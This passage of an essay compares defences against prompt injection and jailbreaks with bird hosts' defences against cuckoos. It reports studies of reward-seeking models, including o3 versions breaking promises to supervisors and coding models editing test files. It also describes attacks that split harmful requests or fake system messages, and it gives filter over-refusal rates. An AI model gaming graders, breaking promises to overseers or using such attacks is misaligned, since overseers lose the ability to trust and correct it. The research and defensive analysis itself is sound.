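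The models might have been recognising and favouring their own writing. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using the same data. After accounting for how attractive each model's writing was to all the others and how strongly each model favoured AI text in general, he found a remaining preference for a model's own text of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). This could easily be chance, whereas the shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones was very large.

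A seller may not need to know which AI a buyer uses, because prose written by one model appeals to many models. Laan and de Polavieja's patterns likewise worked on networks they were not designed for.

The preference may also affect which options an AI receives in the first place. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier findings that some search systems rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, and that similar systems favour AI-made images and videos. One proposed explanation is that the systems treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. AI text tends to be predictable, so it would rank higher even if nobody intended to exploit the cue.

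### What an exploit shows about a model's aims

When a model picks a highly praised tool that cannot do the job, it may be trying to find a capable tool but misjudging which tools are capable. Or it may have learned to seek a grader's approval and picked the tool it expected the grader to like. Both aims lead to the same choice, so a successful exploit does not reveal which one the model has. Likewise, a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick shows that gapes and calls trigger feeding, but not that the warbler has any goal of raising cuckoos.

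Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader wants. They measure this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A model that favours long answers because graders once rewarded them may not be reward-seeking, since it may not represent a grader at all.

The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour and a developer or user who wants the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Without this conflict, a model that wanted to help its users might do what the grader rewarded because it assumed users wanted it too. The researchers used documents rather than describing the grader's preferences in a prompt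 because a capable model may notice that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks they hope for.

Let R₁ be how often the first copy shows the behaviour that its grader rewards, and R₂ how often the second copy shows that same behaviour when its grader rewards the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preferences, and a value near zero means swapping the two parties' preferences makes little difference.

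Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded task success and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the log-odds scale, the difference between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

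The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the belief that graders reward task completion did not create the behaviour. The opposite belief nearly stopped it, which is more telling because a fixed bad habit should have continued whatever graders rewarded.

Similarly, the two coding models that had learned to edit test files became more likely to write code in whatever harmless style they believed the grader preferred. On one such style choice, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. A narrow trick for editing test files would not explain the change, because the documents never mentioned test files.

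The same method could show why a shopping agent favors tools with flattering descriptions. Researchers could teach one copy that graders reward choosing impressive descriptions while users want tools that work, teach another copy the reverse, and show both the same listings. If the agent only has a badly placed boundary, the two copies should make similar mistakes. If it is trying to please a grader, the first copy should choose the praised tool more often. None of the shopping experiments described here varied the agent's beliefs about a grader.

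A second test would be to make the right choice easier to see. A model that selects for capability should make fewer mistakes when the comparison is simple, while one that selects for what graders seem to reward should keep choosing impressive descriptions. In Wang's experiments, praise caused the most errors when the model had to convert units or compare similar numbers, and none when a tool plainly covered the wrong region. Allouah and colleagues found that even when nobody was trying to deceive it, GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time to choose a product that was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. Both findings fit a badly placed decision boundary better than selection for graders' approval, although neither experiment was designed to compare the two explanations.

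A model can also have both a badly placed boundary and a tendency to seek reward. A negative result on Højmark and colleagues' test would be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to use the invented facts during a task even though they could repeat them when asked. If an agent chose the same tools under both sets of beliefs, it might not be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have failed to use its beliefs about the grader.

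## How defences in AI systems compare with those of hosts

Developers can try to catch adversarial input before it causes a mistake, whatever makes the model vulnerable. Some of their methods resemble those of host birds, such as setting rejection thresholds, marking trusted sources and retraining models as attackers change tactics. Developers make less use of variation between individuals, which protects many hosts.

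### Filters and false refusals

A common defence is a classifier, a separate model that scores each input and blocks those that look too much like attacks. As with egg rejection, a stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular detector of prompt injection, caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs at its standard setting. With false alarms cut to 1%, it caught 12.8% of attacks.

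Anthropic uses classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information its developer trained it to withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict prototype that would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. It let through 0.5% of a sample of attacks, compared with about 14% for the same model without classifiers. An improved version refused 1.74% of traffic and let through even fewer of these attacks, but nobody had designed the attacks to beat it.

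Better discrimination can therefore reduce both errors, as it can in hosts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to look for serious breaches, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Users' traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
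| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Each answer checked together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version did better than the first on both measures, but the breach counts are small. If the two systems were equally secure, the final one would still do at least this well about 15% of the time.

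Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false refusals below fixed limits. That method requires no estimate of how common attacks are, but the best threshold depends on their frequency, just as a host's depends on how common parasitism is. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that caught 98.4% of prompt injections with a false alarm rate of 1%, and more than 99% with a rate of 5%. The stricter 5% setting blocks four more of every 100 legitimate inputs and catches at most 1.6 more of every 100 attacks. The table shows how much worse a missed attack must be than a false refusal for the stricter setting to be worthwhile.

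| Share of inputs that are attacks | Minimum cost of a missed attack, in false refusals |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 250,000 |

The last row is close to the rate on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found injected instructions on about 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. Some of these instructions only tried to protect a site's content or detect bots, so harmful ones are rarer. But an agent may meet harmful instructions more often than this, because attackers can put them where agents are likely to look.

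When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. At the threshold Shire and Kim selected for their detector, 89% of alarms would be real if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector that ranked attacks well overall. When 2% of cases were attacks, it gave about 12 false alarms for every true one. It flagged 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult and 12% of ordinary ones, so the number of false alarms also depends on what legitimate users do.

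No threshold can separate inputs that a detector scores the same. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless requests on subjects such as security and system prompts, and their best detector blocked about 31% of them. It gave many of these requests scores as high as those of real attacks. Even at the most favourable threshold that kept overall accuracy high, it blocked 23% on average. These requests are a stress test and not typical traffic, but people who work on security would send many like them.

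A filter can also send doubtful inputs to a slower and better judge, as a redstart takes a longer look at a strange egg. In Anthropic's final system, a first check that uses little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. This works only if the first check can identify doubtful inputs. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested three fast detectors on attacks from several unfamiliar sources, with GPT-5.5 as the second judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each detector had to send on more than 91% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. These false alarms were partly due to the researchers setting the second judge to miss almost no attacks.

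### Copies with the same weaknesses

A cuckoo egg that fools one drongo will probably fail in the next nest, because each female drongo lays her own type of egg. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so an attacker who finds an input that works on one copy can expect it to work on the others. The input may still fail sometimes, because models usually generate text with some randomness and each copy may be working on a different task.

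Attackers do reuse their inputs. Khodayari and colleagues found that a few templates accounted for most of the injected instructions on the web. But when they ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models. A widely copied attack therefore may not work on many models.

Models trained separately differ, but they can still share weaknesses. Altered pictures and Laan and de Polavieja's bird patterns could both fool networks other than their original target. Shire and Kim trained two kinds of neural network as detectors, five times each, from different random starting points. None of the ten could keep its overall accuracy high while blocking fewer than 10% of the harmless security requests. This shared tendency to raise false alarms is only indirect evidence about attacks, but it suggests that training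 again on the same data reproduces much the same weaknesses.

Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity. The two agreed less often than two text classifiers did about which attacks looked dangerous, and together they stopped more attacks than either alone. The researchers weighted the detectors using the same attacks on which they measured the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights worked almost as well.

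The benefit of combining defences depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks and an attack has to get past both. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of attacks succeed, but if they miss the same attacks, 5% do.

Combining filters makes every copy of a system harder to fool, but leaves them all with the same remaining weaknesses. To imitate egg signatures, a developer would have to give different users different filters. With six equally common filters and no shared weaknesses, an attack that beat one would work on about a sixth of users, just as a parasitic egg matches about a sixth of zitting cisticola clutches. This variation would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who could easily try again than it is to a parasitic bird.

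Competing AI products already vary somewhat. In Tang and colleagues' simulated tool market, the two buying agents sometimes responded very differently to the same descriptions, so sellers could not rely on one wording to influence both.

### Marking who may give instructions

Superb fairy-wrens listen for a begging call that their own chicks learn in the egg. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is a label that marks each piece of text as coming from the company that runs the system, the developer of an application, the user or an outside tool such as a search engine. The software around the model adds these labels, and the model's developers train it to give priority to the more trusted sources. This ranking is called an instruction hierarchy.

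*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. The model starts with all possible responses and goes through the instructions from the most to the least trusted source. It keeps only the responses that satisfy each instruction, but ignores any instruction that would leave none. If the developer forbids revealing a PIN and a web page asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the page's request.

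By itself, this rule does not stop an injected instruction that conflicts with no higher-priority instruction. If a product page contained an instruction to mention a warranty, and neither the developer nor the user had said anything about that, the rule would let the agent comply. The rule also does not protect against a listing that merely praises a product, since praise is not an instruction.

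Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini, a small 2025 model, to follow the hierarchy. They then paid 127 people to try to make it break the rules, for example by revealing a secret or using a banned word. The attackers could revise their attempts after each failure.

| Model attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36.2% |
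| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor checking its answers | 43 | 7.1% |

These tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks, so they are not a strict test of how far the training generalises. The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on one separate set, but only from 88% to 91% on another.

The training also had to prevent false refusals. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that an attacker had reworded to look forbidden, and penalised the model for refusing them. Without these requests, the model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score on tests of harmless requests fell from 95% to 83%. The model could evidently do well on the attacks partly by refusing anything suspicious.

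In one respect, a label should favour the defender more than a fairy-wren's password does, because an outsider who writes a web page normally cannot change the label that the software attaches to it. But the outsider can write text that looks like a message from a more trusted source, and the model may respond to that. *IH-Challenge* includes attacks of this kind, with a fake system message that gives authority to the attacker. Training made the model better at resisting them.

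The underlying difficulty is that the model processes the labels and the text in the same way. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which people type database commands into web forms. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely, because a database can treat what a visitor types purely as data. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing built into it separates data from instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the trained hierarchy as brittle, citing tests in which commercial models gave too much weight to a less trusted request.

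David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally preventable. OpenAI agrees, at least about web browsers run by AI, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Labels may still help. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injected instructions less often when they received a web page with its structure intact than as plain text, apparently because the structure helped to show which parts were content.

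David C recommends limiting what a successful attack can do. He cites a rule that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use. Ordinary software can enforce this without detecting which emails are attacks. Reed warblers that stop feeding any chick after a certain time have a similar defence, which works however well the chick imitates their own. Both defences have drawbacks, since an agent with few privileges is less useful and a strict time limit could make warblers abandon slow-growing young.

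### Training against known attacks

Hosts that reject one kind of egg give an advantage to parasites that lay another. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 classifier system checked requests and answers separately, and testers found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One split a harmful request into several harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answer. Anthropic responded by checking each answer together with its request, which roughly halved the rate of serious breaches.

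The 2025 classifiers did well against attacks absent from their training. Sharma and colleagues tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used different methods, and under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. But the researchers had assembled those attempts in advance, and a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks is an easier test than a person who keeps searching for attacks the defence misses.

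*IH-Challenge* shows the same difference more directly. During training, an attacking model wrote new attacks against the current version of the defending model, so the defender faced harder attacks as it improved. After training, it resisted several kinds of attack it had not seen. But when Guo and colleagues froze the defender and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising. Adding a monitor slowed the rise but did not stop it.

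Training on known cases can also fail to correct false alarms. Shire and Kim retrained their best detector with 419 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The share of harmless test requests it blocked fell from 48% to 0.1% for those the researchers had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% for those from public collections. Using more or fewer of the extra examples made no consistent difference. The detector had apparently learned to recognise one style of harmless request. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on requests from the public collections would help.

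Developers now search for new attacks before outsiders find them, whereas hosts cannot practise against parasites that do not yet exist. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to exploit the company's browser agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the attacker found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI released a retrained model in response.

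### Where birds and AI systems differ

A human attacker can study a failed attempt and change it within minutes, whereas a cuckoo cannot alter an egg after a host rejects it. Her line improves only because some females happen to leave more descendants than others. David C advises developers to watch for failed attempts, because attackers usually need several before they succeed, but developers will not see the failures of an attacker who practises offline on a copy of the model.

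A persistent attacker should succeed considerably more often than the success rate for one attempt suggests. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an average attempt on the trained model succeeded 0.4% of the time. If every attempt independently had this chance, attackers would succeed on about 19% of tasks within 52 attempts and on half within 173. They actually succeeded on 11.7%, probably because some tasks were much harder than others.

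Defenders of AI systems also adapt faster than hosts. A developer can give a new defence to every copy of a system at once, whereas resistance in a bird population has to spread from parents to young. A useful gene may need a dozen generations or more to become common, although individual birds can adjust sooner. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and had released a retrained model for it by late December. A redesign can take longer. Anthropic's papers on its two classifier systems were a year apart.

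A parasite also needs its host to keep functioning. A common cuckoo chick depends on its foster parents for about five weeks, so exhausting them would harm the chick too. If parasites ruin too many nests, they may run out of hosts. Similarly, a seller who manipulates shopping agents will stop making sales if people no longer trust the agents. By contrast, someone who uses an injected instruction to empty a bank account needs the agent to obey only once, so self-interest doesn't limit the damage. The same is true of some instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, whose purpose was simply to disrupt AI systems.

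Hosts and AI systems also differ in who is harmed by errors. A host loses its own young whether it throws out its own egg or raises a cuckoo, so selection favours a balance between the two errors. The developer of an AI filter sets the threshold, but false refusals affect legitimate users, and a missed attack may harm someone who never used the system. The developer may therefore choose a threshold that suits neither the users nor the potential victims.

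Calculating a host's best threshold from average losses makes sense for a bird that may breed again and a population with thousands of nests, but average losses are a poor guide when one failure could do permanent harm. If each attack on a powerful AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster after a million independent attempts would be 63%. A better filter would delay that outcome, but limits on what the system can do might prevent it. The software company TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from security agencies in five countries, which recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when organisations use AI agents.

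A more general objection to arguing from evolution to AI is that natural selection and training work differently. Selection preserves random variants that leave more offspring. Training calculates how to change a model's weights to improve its score, and developers can inspect the result and choose new data. Whether and how quickly hosts evolved a defence is therefore weak evidence about what developers will achieve.

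The objection has less force against comparisons that do not depend on how a system came about. Any receiver that judges overlapping cues by a threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, whether selection or a programmer set the threshold. Rademaker and colleagues found the same mathematical weakness in models of immune cells and in neural networks. Immune cells can ignore many weak signals, and the researchers used this defence to make a small network that reads handwritten digits harder to fool. This is some evidence that a biological defence can work in a machine, though recognising digits is far simpler than judging whether a web page contains an attack.

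Analogies can also mislead people about which defences are possible. David C worries that programmers who compare prompt injection with SQL injection will expect a complete cure. The comparison with birds could instead lead people to overlook defences that hosts lack. A developer can prevent an agent that reads strangers' emails from sending money, whereas a reed warbler cannot stop a cuckoo chick from eating the food meant for her own young.
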